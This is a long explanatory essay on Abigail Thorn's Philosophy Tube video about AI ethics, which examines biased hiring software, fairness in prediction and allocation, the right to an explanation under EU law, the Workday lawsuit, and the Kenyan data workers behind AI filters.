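# Philosophy Tube's "Here's What Ethical AI Really Means" and its critique of AI risk talk

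## Abigail Thorn, the video and how viewers received it

*AI is an Ethical Nightmare* is a 2023 video essay on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Abigail Thorn, a British actress and playwright with a philosophy degree, made it for Philosophy Tube, the YouTube channel she has run since 2013. Early on, she sets aside the fear that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity and turns to software that companies and governments already use, such as programs that rate job applicants or judge people at parole hearings. People who work on AI disagree, sometimes bitterly, about which of these concerns deserves more attention, and Thorn argues to a general audience that current uses should come first.

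The video has had more than one title. TheTVDB's episode guide to *Philosophy Tube* lists it as *What Ethical AI Really Means*, a shorter form of *Here's What Ethical AI Really Means*, and gives a release date of 13 October 2023 and a running time of 55 minutes. On YouTube it is now called *AI is an Ethical Nightmare*. The video is partly an explainer, as the old title suggests, and partly a verdict, as the new one suggests.

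### The channel

Thorn started Philosophy Tube in 2013, while a student at the University of St Andrews, in response to the tripling of university tuition fees in England the year before. She wanted to "give away my MA in philosophy free" to people without her opportunities, according to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices. She first planned to record her lectures and upload them, but the university would not allow it, so she explained the ideas to a webcam herself, beginning with Descartes. She graduated in 2015 at the top of her year (the Scottish MA is a first degree) and completed a second MA, in acting, at East 15 Acting School in 2017.

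Philosophy Tube earns money from YouTube advertising and viewers' pledges on the crowdfunding site Patreon. The streaming service Nebula also carries Thorn's work, and the AI video begins with an invitation to watch it there without adverts. By 2026 the channel had about 1.67 million subscribers and 132 million total views.

In 2018 Thorn moved into a studio and began to use sets, costumes and characters. She cited ContraPoints, a channel that mixes philosophy and drag-influenced theatre, as one inspiration. One of her recurring characters is Kelly Slaughter, a technology boss who works her staff day and night and thinks her facial recognition program is feminist because an all-female team built it. The joke anticipates a good part of the AI video. A more diverse team may build a better tool, but that leaves open whether anyone should use the tool at all. The format is still fairly academic.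 TV Tropes notes that Thorn lists her sources and further reading below each video, so viewers can check her claims.

Thorn had already made videos on data mining, Elon Musk and transhumanism (the hope of improving human beings by technical means), and in February 2023 she made one on effective altruism. Some members of that movement praised the video even though it criticized them. One reply, *On Philosophy Tube's video on Effective Altruism*, compliments the "fantastic lighting and flashy outfits", and another, *Some Reflections on Philosophy Tube's "The Rich Have Their Own Ethics"*, calls the criticism well researched and made in good faith.

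### The terms

*AI ethics* is work on harms from AI systems in use, such as bias, opacity and exploited labour. *AI safety* is work on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, especially with very capable AI. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had taken leave from his university that year to work on safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Aaronson said the two communities "despise each other", like the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. Before taking the job, he had thought ethics and safety were one subject, as an outsider would expect.

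Neither label, "ethics" or "safety", fits very well. Thinking about what the living owe to future people is also ethics, and a biased parole program is unsafe for the prisoners it misclassifies. Calling loss of control a "long-term" worry is also doubtful, since it may do serious harm within a decade.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions vary. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers or users intend. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. *Effective altruism* is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and *longtermism* is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Many people hold several of these concerns together, but a person can hold one without the others.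 For example, someone who expects an AI catastrophe in ten years has reason to worry about it even if they don't care about the far future.

Thorn describes AGI as "a digital consciousness that surpasses humanity" and that might decide to get rid of us. The usual definition of AGI does not include consciousness. Metcalf's short teaching essay *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) separates "weak" AI, which only acts as if it had humanlike mental states, from "strong" AI, which would really have them. A system that is weak in this sense could still do the work of a chemist or a general, and it could do enormous damage pursuing a badly chosen goal. The fear that Thorn postpones therefore does not depend on machines being conscious, so a viewer who finds digital consciousness far-fetched does not yet have a reason to dismiss that fear.

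### What Thorn argues

Thorn opens the video by asking whether AI is going to destroy the world. She attributes one answer to an unnamed "they": AI is coming, it is inevitable, and we had better teach it to be good and hope it listens. She says a lot of money, effort and anxiety is going into the alignment of AGI, though she gives no figures, and points out that AGI does not exist. She says she will return to alignment later. The AI that does exist in 2023 is a collection of very different tools, all called AI. She lists algorithms for parole, hiring and credit, security systems that recognise faces and voices, and generators of text and images like ChatGPT and DALL-E.

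Her reason for the order is that ethical dilemmas arise "before we get anywhere close to Skynet", the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. That is true, but it doesn't rule out the Skynet dilemmas being real too. To show that they deserve less attention, Thorn would need a further argument, about how likely they are or who gains from talk of them.

The published transcript, taken from YouTube's automatic captions, stops at 11 minutes 25 seconds, about a fifth of the way through the video. In that part, Thorn tries out two ways of making AI ethical.

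One option is to build the system better. Thorn divides an automated decision into two steps. A model makes a prediction about a person, and then the person gets or does not get something because of it. More varied data could help if the prediction is inaccurate, and the builders can constrain the results if the allocation is unfair. Her examples are a hiring program at Amazon and an invented university scholarship. In the scholarship example the two fixes conflict, because a fairer result can mean a less accurate prediction or more money lost. Once that happens, Thorn says, "we're talking about political philosophy", and people disagree about what kind of society to live in.

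The other is to police AI better. It will never be perfect, so people need options when it goes wrong. Thorn draws on the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (the captions misspell her surname as "Brendenberg"), who proposes a right to an explanation for anyone whose life an automated decision affects. Vredenburgh teaches in the same small academic community as the people who fear superhuman AI. LSE's *The Politics and Philosophy of AI* (2024) announces the recording of a panel she shared with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has become one of the best-known people warning of that danger.

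Thorn then raises problems with the proposal. A company could explain how its model works in general, or it could tell one applicant what would have changed the result. The second kind, a *counterfactual explanation*, is more useful, but only if it is true, and many models are too complicated for their own makers to trace. Engineers can build a simpler model that imitates the first and take the explanation from that, which Thorn compares to the old lady who swallowed a spider to catch a fly. A dishonest company can also use the second model to lie. By the time Thorn asks again how to make ethical AI, both of her answers have run into problems, and each fix has brought a new one.

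### What the jokes carry, and what they carry past

Thorn does much of this through role play. She plays the owner of recruitment software that has just rejected an application from "you", and a moment later "we" are the ones building a crooked system. This gives the viewer a stake in the dry procedural question of what explanation a firm owes an applicant, first as the applicant and then as the builder.

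Thorn uses the mock line of code in a similar way. She describes a simple constraint on a hiring model: if women send 30% of the applications, they must get 30% of the job offers. She jokes that this makes the AI ethical, and that all it took was "if evil, then don't". The line returns in the scholarship case as "if racism then don't", where it plainly settles nothing, because the university has to decide how much accuracy and money it will give up, and for whose benefit. The repetition makes her point that a computer can enforce a rule about fairness, but somebody has to choose the rule. The joke is less fair to the engineers, since a 30% rule is a definite policy with measurable costs, and a person can propose it while knowing that it is a political choice. Still, Thorn supports her point by working through a case rather than relying on the joke.

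She relies on it more in the joke about chief executives. She asks whether an image search for "CEO" should be accurate and show mostly men, which may reinforce a sexist assumption, or show the world we want, "where CEOs of all genders are guillotined for their crimes". Viewers would expect her to propose a balanced set of photographs, so the joke quickly shows that people want different worlds. But Thorn then moves on without saying what the search engine should show, and viewers who laughed may not notice. She also gives no evidence for the crimes.

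Thorn illustrates the right to an explanation with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which Joseph K. is arrested, never learns the charge and is finally executed. This is her best comparison, because it shows a harm that talk of accuracy misses. K. cannot defend himself or improve his position because he does not know what he is supposed to have done. An applicant whom a machine rejects without explanation has a small version of the same problem. But K. faces a court that can kill him, while most automated refusals come from firms that the applicant can walk away from. The comparison also leaves out human recruiters, who have always turned people down without giving a reason. If that was tolerable, Thorn needs to explain what the software makes worse. One possible answer is scale, since one program can refuse the same person at many firms.

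In the "racism machine" sketch, Thorn imagines a company that deliberately builds a biased hiring model and a second model to invent innocent reasons for what the first one does. The second machine insists that the first merely has "legitimate concerns" and that its critics are silencing artificial voices. Thorn then reports that researchers proposed this trick in a 2019 paper, under the name fairwashing, and built a working version called LaundryML. The comic timing is excellent, and the sketch is honest because its absurd case has a real counterpart. The experiment shows that the deception is possible, but not how often companies practise it. The imagined company's deliberate bias also fits awkwardly with Thorn's own Amazon example, where nobody set out to discriminate. She ends by joking that LaundryML later got a job writing for the *Telegraph*. The joke is an accusation against the newspaper,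 and a viewer who already dislikes the *Telegraph* will take it as one more fact.

### Viewers and teachers

The evidence of how viewers received the video is anecdotal but mostly positive. On Lemmy, a volunteer-run network of discussion forums, one viewer recommended it to anyone interested in the ethics of using AI. This viewer reported having a degree in AI and a passion for its ethics, and warned that people without that background might get less out of the video. Someone who followed the recommendation found it informative and entertaining, and liked how Thorn tied the technical issues to larger social problems. A third commenter also vouched for it, jokingly listing their credentials as "am potato". Praise from a self-selected fan of the channel is weak evidence that an argument is good, though the first viewer's recommendation does suggest that someone with a degree in the subject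 found the basics acceptable.

At least one teacher has used the video in class. *Guest*, a page from an introductory course called AI 101 at an unnamed university, assigns it as a guest lecture, partly because the lecturer's voice needed a rest and a professional video has better sound and subtitles than most recorded talks. In the discussion questions, students compare how they would have described AI and its central ethical concerns before and after watching. They also discuss what they learned from "non-technical or perhaps non-STEM specialists", a description that fits Thorn reasonably well. The last question is whether "large scale computing" would be a more accurate name for AI, which follows up her complaint that one word covers too many different tools.

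People have also used Thorn's scripts in their own arguments. In a 2025 Lemmy thread titled *Lemmy be like*, which ran to 419 posts, users argued about whether hostility to AI had gone too far. One participant wrote that AI is a tool like a hammer, which can build a house or smash a skull, and that nobody puts the hammer in jail. Another answered with the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" and pasted in a long passage from Philosophy Tube. The passage comes from an earlier video, which TheTVDB dates to 22 April 2022. Lifeboat Foundation's *Transhumanism* gives the video's full title as *Transhumanism: "The World's Most Dangerous Idea"*.

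In that script Thorn argues that a tool can have values built into it. She takes from Martin Heidegger the observation that a carpenter at work stops noticing the hammer and attends only to the nail. She also cites an experiment in which monkeys used a rake to reach food, and neurons that normally respond to things near the hand started responding to things near the end of the rake. She takes from Bruno Latour the idea that a person with a tool is a new compound agent, so a man with a gun has possibilities for action that neither has alone. She concludes that we should ask what kind of people a new technology will turn us into. The forum user thought Elon Musk's adjustments to his company's chatbot, Grok, had already settled the matter for AI. Others were unmoved. The long quotation got 7 votes, and a post telling the critics of AI to get over it got 19.

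The same passage came up in another exchange, where someone who defended AI as a tool claimed Thorn for the opposite side. They read her as objecting not to technology itself but to the idea that it can cure the troubles of capitalism, and as blaming the economic system for most of the harm people attribute to AI. Both readings have some support. The 2022 script does include the claim that tools shape their users, which supports the first. The opening of the AI video fits the second reading better, since the university wants to save money, the campus police harass the students, and the racism machine is racist because a company wanted it to be.

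## Biased hiring tools and the right to an explanation

Thorn's first example of AI going wrong is a program Amazon built to rate job applicants. She says Amazon experimented with it in 2018 and had to scrap it when it started to mark down women, but 2018 is actually the year the public found out. Dastin (2018) broke the story for Reuters that October in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on people familiar with the project. They said that a team in Edinburgh started work in 2014, and that Amazon noticed the bias by 2015 and disbanded the team by early 2017.

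The team wanted software that could take 100 résumés and pick out the best five. It built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. It trained them on ten years of applications to Amazon, most of them from men. The models gave little weight to ordinary programming skills, since so many applicants listed them. They favoured verbs like "executed" and "captured", which turned up more often on male engineers' résumés. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges.

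Whether Thorn's remedy of more varied data would have worked depends on where the data came from. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman explains that a program looking for résumés like the old ones will almost certainly reproduce the existing workforce. Training it on another ten years of the same kind of applications would produce the same result. Amazon's engineers tried editing the models to ignore the offending terms, but could not be sure the software wouldn't use other stand-ins for sex.

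Thorn also says that the program "offer[ed] jobs mainly to men", which goes beyond the evidence, because the program only recommended candidates. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The program also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random by the time Amazon abandoned it. The case is good evidence that bias can get into a system unintentionally, but much weaker evidence that women lost jobs.

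### Prediction and allocation

The captions credit Thorn's split between prediction and allocation to a "data scientist Faber", who is probably Fabian Beigang. LSE (2022) introduced Beigang as a PhD student in philosophy. Beigang's *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (2022) makes the same argument in detail.

Beigang's example is a bank loan. Alice earns $35,000 a year and has never missed a payment. A predictive model uses those two facts to estimate a 14.8% chance that she will default. The bank has a separate decision rule, which is to refuse anyone at 30% or above, so Alice gets the loan. The bank could improve the model or change the rule separately. The 14.8% estimate can be judged for accuracy, but the 30% cut-off can't, because it depends on how the bank weighs a bad loan against a lost customer.

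Either step can go wrong without the other. Beigang imagines an employer who believes that women can't work hard and marks a female applicant down for it, but hires her anyway because her rival is so weak. The belief is defective, but the outcome is fair. Another employer knows that people settle in faster if a parent already works at the company, and prefers them for that reason. Although this prediction is accurate, using it is unfair to children of recent immigrants, who rarely have such a parent and so lose out even if they are just as talented and diligent.

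Thorn's summary leaves out some of this. She describes the fault in the first step as inaccuracy, but Beigang is concerned with errors that fall systematically on one group. A model can be right about most people and still be wrong about most members of a small minority. For the second step, she offers only her 30% rule, while Beigang treats that kind of proportional share as one principle among several. Under equality of opportunity, for instance, the jobs would go to whoever has the best education, experience and test results, even if the shares were uneven.

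Prediction involves contested choices, as allocation does, so it is not a job only for engineers. COMPAS, a program that some US courts use in bail and sentencing decisions, became notorious in 2016, when an analysis showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future offenders much more often than white ones. Others doubted that unequal error rates were the right test. Later proofs showed that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic system can equalise both its error rates and the reliability of its labels across the groups, so someone has to choose between them. Lazar and Stone's *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) argues that predictions are subject to their own standards of justice, and that engineers are responsible for meeting them.

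### The scholarship dilemma

Thorn's invented university wants to give scholarships to students likely to reach a certain grade, so that it doesn't waste money. Its students of colour drop out more often than white students because of faculty racism, a shortage of affordable housing and harassment by campus police. Race therefore helps predict who will finish, though the students are not to blame. If the university makes the model ignore race, the predictions get worse. If it reserves a share of the offers, some scholarships go to students less likely to succeed. Thorn would accept that result, but she regards the choice as political.

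She doesn't say how many graduates a fairer allocation would lose, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the university awards 100 scholarships a year, and to reach a fair share it must move 15 of them from students with a predicted 87% chance of finishing to students with a predicted 84% chance. The expected number of graduates would fall by 15 × 0.03, or 0.45, a year, which is roughly one every two years.

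Arithmetic cannot show that having 0.45 fewer graduates is acceptable. Someone who sees a scholarship as a reward for promise will point to the 15 students who lost one. But the size of the loss still matters, because many people who disagree about justice in general would accept losing half a graduate, and some of them would change their minds if the gap were 30 percentage points and the loss 4.5 graduates. Thorn is right that the final choice is political, but she moves to political philosophy before finding out how much is at stake.

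The dilemma also depends on what the university chooses to predict. It predicts who will finish, but it could predict whom a scholarship would help to finish. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the students with an 87% chance of finishing would have an 85% chance without a scholarship, while those at 84% would fall to 70%. Moving the 15 scholarships from the first group to the second would then mean 0.3 fewer graduates in the first group and 2.1 more in the second. The university would see a small loss among scholarship holders but gain 1.8 graduates across the whole student body. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers (2023)* makes the related point that a prediction doesn't determine what decision to make. The university could equally treat a forecast that a student may drop out as a reason to find that student somewhere to live.

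Better conditions would remove this trade-off. If mistreatment explains the whole gap, ending it would bring both groups to the same completion rate, and the 0.45 would fall to zero. This is close to what Lazar and Stone call the maximalist view: "Build just societies, not just algorithms." But this year's applicants need an answer now, and a model trained on old records will keep predicting that students of colour will leave until the university retrains it. Until then, the university would be refusing people money because of harm it does to them. On the equality-of-opportunity principle in Beigang's second hiring case, that is a bad reason to refuse someone even when the forecast is accurate. Even with better conditions, there would be more applicants than scholarships, so the university would still have to decide what the scholarships are for.

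### Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation

Kate Vredenburgh's article *The Right to Explanation* opens with Josef K.'s arrest, as Thorn's discussion does, and then turns to a real case. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model to rate its schoolteachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. Nobody could tell the fired teachers why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

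Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to influence the rules they live under, plan around them, and challenge mistakes. They need this most in institutions they can't realistically avoid and where others hold power over them. Thorn reports that unexplained decisions will undermine trust in institutions such as courts. Vredenburgh's main argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how people feel. Even if defendants all trust a court, it is illegitimate if it never tells them the rules.

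Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfairness is no substitute for an explanation. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs that he was qualified for and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a father who could do this, and without the employer's reasons for using the test, they can't tell whether a red score is grounds for complaint.

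Vredenburgh proposes a narrower right than the video does. She wants decision-makers to explain their general rules and the reasons for them, and wants people to have free expert help, rather like a caseworker in a welfare office. She is cautious about hiring because a single job application matters less than, say, a refusal of credit. She therefore finds it reasonable that employers have to justify themselves under US discrimination law only once there is evidence of a problem.

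Knowing a program's general rules can help people challenge its decisions, even without an explanation of their own case. The Australian government's program for detecting welfare overpayments assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year, so seasonal workers got false debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see the mistake and contest it.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply explanations that would serve these moral purposes, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. That would suit a regulator with thousands of cases to compare, but it offers less to a rejected applicant, who has only one outcome to go on.

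### Counterfactual explanations

Thorn prefers counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision. In her example, you would have got the job if you had spelled the company's name correctly. Vredenburgh expressly distinguishes her own proposal from this kind of explanation.

Suppose a hiring program gives 10 points for each year of experience and 15 for a certificate, subtracts 15 for a long career break, and invites everyone with at least 60 points to an interview. An applicant with six years' experience, one long break and no certificate scores 45. The firm can truthfully tell her that a certificate would have got her the interview. She would also have got it without the career break, which might matter in a discrimination claim, since women take more career breaks to look after children. Which change is "smallest" depends on how the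 firm measures size, so the firm has some freedom to choose the less embarrassing counterfactual while still telling the truth.

This program is simple enough to check by hand, but many real ones are not, and Thorn asks how the firm could prove its claim in that case. In principle the firm can correct the spelling and run the application again, without understanding the model. The applicant can't do this herself. She has to trust that the firm ran the test, and that it used the same version of the model and the same competing applicants. Even then, she learns only that the change works for her, not why.

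The simpler imitation that Thorn describes, known as a surrogate model, allows a more general explanation. Its rules are readable, and engineers can feed new cases to both models and check how often the answers match. If they match for 95 people in 100, the simple rules are a decent guide to what the complicated model usually does. But the explanation is wrong for the other five, and none of them can tell. As LaundryML showed, such explanations can also make a biased system look fair. Vredenburgh accepts that simplified models can create an illusion of understanding. She answers that institutions should not make decisions that can seriously harm someone using a process that nobody can explain well enough for people to follow its rules.

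### The law since the video

Thorn was a little too confident when she told viewers in 2023 that a right to explanation was already law in places like the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

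The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened the claim. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025, in an Austrian case, it held that a person refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be acceptable, which is very close to Thorn's counterfactual.

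The EU AI Act's *Article 86* adds a separate right to an explanation for people affected by decisions based on "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software. The GDPR's rule covers fully automated decisions, but according to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the newer right applies even when a human makes the final decision. This could matter a good deal, because few employers admit to letting software reject people with no human involved.

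The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. For employment and education, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Garrigues. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, and the amended Act's *Article 113* keeps August 2026 as the general starting date. However, the provisions that define a high-risk system were also postponed, so a rejected applicant would probably struggle to use the right before the end of 2027.

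In the United States, the main test is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software thousands of employers use to handle applications. *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Derek Mobley, who is over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. Mobley alleges discrimination by age, race and disability. Workday replies that it only sells software and that employers make the decisions. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly handed it part of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI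 Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard at that stage is low.

More than 15,000 people have joined the case against Workday. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It argues that for most of them "there is no evidence" that its AI features ever scored or ranked them. It also says that 112 employers had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, but applicants described the same rejections and silences from both. If this is true, it seriously weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections. The court has not ruled on these arguments, and a hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

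Workday's argument also unintentionally supports the right to an explanation. When Dastin reported on Amazon in 2018, critics of hiring software were already warning that applicants might never know an employer had used it. Eight years later, thousands of people are in court without being able to show whether a program ever assessed them. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data in the case doesn't record it. Europe has begun to address this lack of data. The 2026 amendments that delayed the high-risk rules also give companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

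### Language models and human recruiters

Amazon's program learned from one company's files, but employers can now give résumés to a general language model like those behind ChatGPT. The evidence on these models is more mixed than the Amazon story suggests. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with a method economists use on human employers, comparing how a screener treats matched applications that signal different races or sexes. Each model screened more than 24,000 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. OpenAI's 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no racial gap. On sex, all the models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gap.

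So the bias Thorn warned about was real in the technology of her day, and developers seem to have reduced it or, in some cases, overcorrected. That gives some support to "build it better", the remedy she thought inadequate. But an average bias near zero can hide biases in opposite directions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models favoured non-white candidates over white ones when the job advert used inclusive language, and did the opposite when it used coded talk of cultural fit. An employer could therefore buy a model that showed no bias in testing and reintroduce bias through the wording of an advert.

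Audit results also call for some caution. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that an audit's design can affect its result about as much as the applicants' demographics do. A screener that treats applicants equally may also be unable to tell good candidates from bad ones, so *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) audits competence as well as bias, and Amazon's tool would have failed both checks.

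Human recruiters are biased too. In the classic American experiment, "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?", researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names. The gap that GPT-3.5-turbo showed in favour of white applicants resembles the one researchers have measured in human employers. If a firm replaces biased recruiters with a model that shows no gap, applicants of colour are better off, and a campaign to keep the software out would hurt them. Software is also easier to test, because researchers can give it the same résumé 24,000 times with only the name changed, whereas a recruiter put through that test couldn't be expected to react honestly.

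Vredenburgh applies the right to an explanation to any powerful institution whose rules people can't see, including those that don't use algorithms, such as Kafka's court. On this view, the bias of human recruiters is a reason to demand explanations from them too. She adds that the standard for software should be at least as strict, partly because explanations from software are often easier to produce.

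Software still differs from a prejudiced recruiter in scale. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and if a flawed ranking feature kept marking down the same person across employers, none of them would see the pattern. Workday replies that each customer decides which features to switch on and how to set them up, so applicants don't all face a single screening process.

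## Data workers and the hype around AI

Many AI systems learn partly from *data workers*, people who are paid to label, rate or filter training material. Critics of AI often connect these workers to the industry's marketing, arguing that AI looks like magic partly because the public never sees them. The published transcript of Thorn's video breaks off before any discussion of data workers, so the argument here comes from the scholar Kate Crawford and various journalists and labour researchers, not from Thorn.

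Thorn has a personal connection to the subject. Philosophy Tube was one of 48,000 YouTube channels whose material went into the Pile, a large collection of training text, according to Passionfruit's *Data-Scraping Philosophy Tube Puts Ethical AI Into the Pile*. Nobody asked her permission or paid her. She said companies were selling something she had put "a little bit of my heart and soul into". The newsletter also reports that she made the AI video after someone used a generative program to turn her effective altruism video into pornography of her without her consent.

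### How people train a model

Training starts with examples, many of which developers copy from what people have put online, as they did with Thorn's scripts. For some tasks the examples also need labels. If a program is to tell cats from tigers, somebody has to record which animal is in each of a great many pictures. The program predicts an answer, compares it with the label, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the same mistake less likely. For a chatbot to write an autopsy report, contract workers have to go through thousands of crime scene images, according to Agence France-Presse reporting that Futurism summarised in October 2025.

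A language model learns to write by predicting the next word in a huge body of text. This requires no labels, but it doesn't by itself make the model helpful or polite. Workers therefore read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. From thousands of these choices, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the second model. Workers also mark violent and sexual material so that developers can remove it from the training data or build a filter that catches it later. Developers now use AI models for part of this labelling, although an opinion piece in Computer Weekly claims that humans do all of it.

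The AI company rarely employs these people directly. It may post the work on an online platform, where some tasks pay as little as a cent each, as Furze notes in *Teaching AI Ethics 2026* (2026). Or it may hire an outsourcing firm, which takes on staff for the length of the project. Ashly Jiju, of Oxford University's Fairwork project, described a typical outsourced job on a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026). A worker in Kenya might have four months' work, sometimes six days a week, with a daily target that a team leader sets to meet the client's requirements. Managers monitor the worker constantly and can penalise anyone who misses the target. With so many intermediaries, workers often don't know whose product they are building.

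Jiju's colleague Ayca Ergin retold a story from the book *Feeding the Machine* about a content moderator, a person who checks posts for a social media platform. The moderator came across a video of a family member being killed. She wanted to go home, but leaving would have lowered her work rate, so her manager suggested that she finish the day and take the next one off.

### Sama and ChatGPT's filter

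The best-documented case is Sama, a San Francisco company that employed data workers in Nairobi. In January 2023, TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* revealed that OpenAI had hired Sama to help make ChatGPT less toxic. Social media companies had already shown that a program could learn to detect hate speech from labelled examples, and OpenAI wanted a similar detector for its chatbot. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of snippets of text, which Sama's staff read and sorted into types of violence, hate and sexual abuse. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) recounts that some passages described child abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail.

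The labellers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of their work, more than nine times the lowest wage, according to documents described in the Inquirer. Sama had to cover tax, managers and offices from the difference, so not all of it was profit.

One worker called the job "torture". Billy Perrigo, who broke the story, had previously interviewed people who watched violent videos for Facebook. He admitted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* that it took him a while to grasp how traumatic just reading could be.

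Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) reports that OpenAI confirmed Kenyan workers had contributed to the filter. Sama presented itself as an "ethical AI" company that had helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. It had also begun a second project for OpenAI, labelling images, some of them illegal under US law, but it cancelled all its work for the company in February 2022. Sama said it was worried about the content. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* reports that Sama's employees heard it was because of bad publicity from TIME's earlier investigation of Sama's work for Facebook.

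OpenAI had a good reason to want the filter, since a chatbot that produces descriptions of child abuse would also harm people, and somebody had to read the examples. The complaint is about the workers' pay and how little help they got.

### Organising, lawsuits and the end of Sama

On 1 May 2023, 150 content moderators met at a Nairobi hotel and voted to form a union, the first of its kind in the world according to the IRL podcast episode *The Humans in the Machine*. Kenya now also has a Data Labelers Association. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame. He then went on to a second job, exchanging sexual messages with lonely people while posing as an AI chatbot. He told 404 Media in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and that the work damaged his marriage. The association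 wants better pay and benefits, proper mental health care, and an end to the harsh non-disclosure agreements that keep workers quiet.

Former Facebook moderators have been in court with Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, since 2022 over low wages and poor psychological support. Sama stopped moderating but kept labelling data for Meta, and its workers reviewed raw, often graphic footage from Meta's camera glasses, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *AI and the Exploitation of Kenyan Workers* (2026). Meta then ended the contract, and Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported the redundancies in April. By November Sama was telling creditors that it would liquidate, blaming the lawsuits (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026), though losing such a large client must have hurt it too.

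The dispute over the moderators' mental health continues, as Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*. Whether the courts hold Meta responsible now matters more to the workers, because a contractor in liquidation may have little left to pay them. However, Kenya's Senate passed a bill to make local outsourcing firms, rather than their foreign clients, answer such claims, and 35 tech workers are challenging it, according to Temple Law's *Invisible Pillars of AI*.

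Some data work has become well paid. As models improved, developers needed doctors, lawyers and programmers to write harder problems and mark the answers. Mercor, a company that recruits these specialists, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. But the high pay goes to people whose knowledge is scarce. Workers at outsourcing firms told Fairwork that when they complain of exhaustion, managers tell them they can leave and somebody else will have the job tomorrow.

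### Is it better than the alternatives?

Defenders of the industry reply that even its low-paid jobs may be better than the alternatives. The conservative news site The Post Millennial, in *OpenAI used Kenyan workers to filter child sex abuse, bestiality material*, calculated that Sama's lowest-paid labellers earned about $2,851 a year, 44% more than Kenya's national average of $1,979. Sama also used to claim that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, asks whether they did. Even if they did, Sama would need to compare its workers with similar people who never worked there to show that the jobs caused the increase, since many young people earn more after four years anyway.

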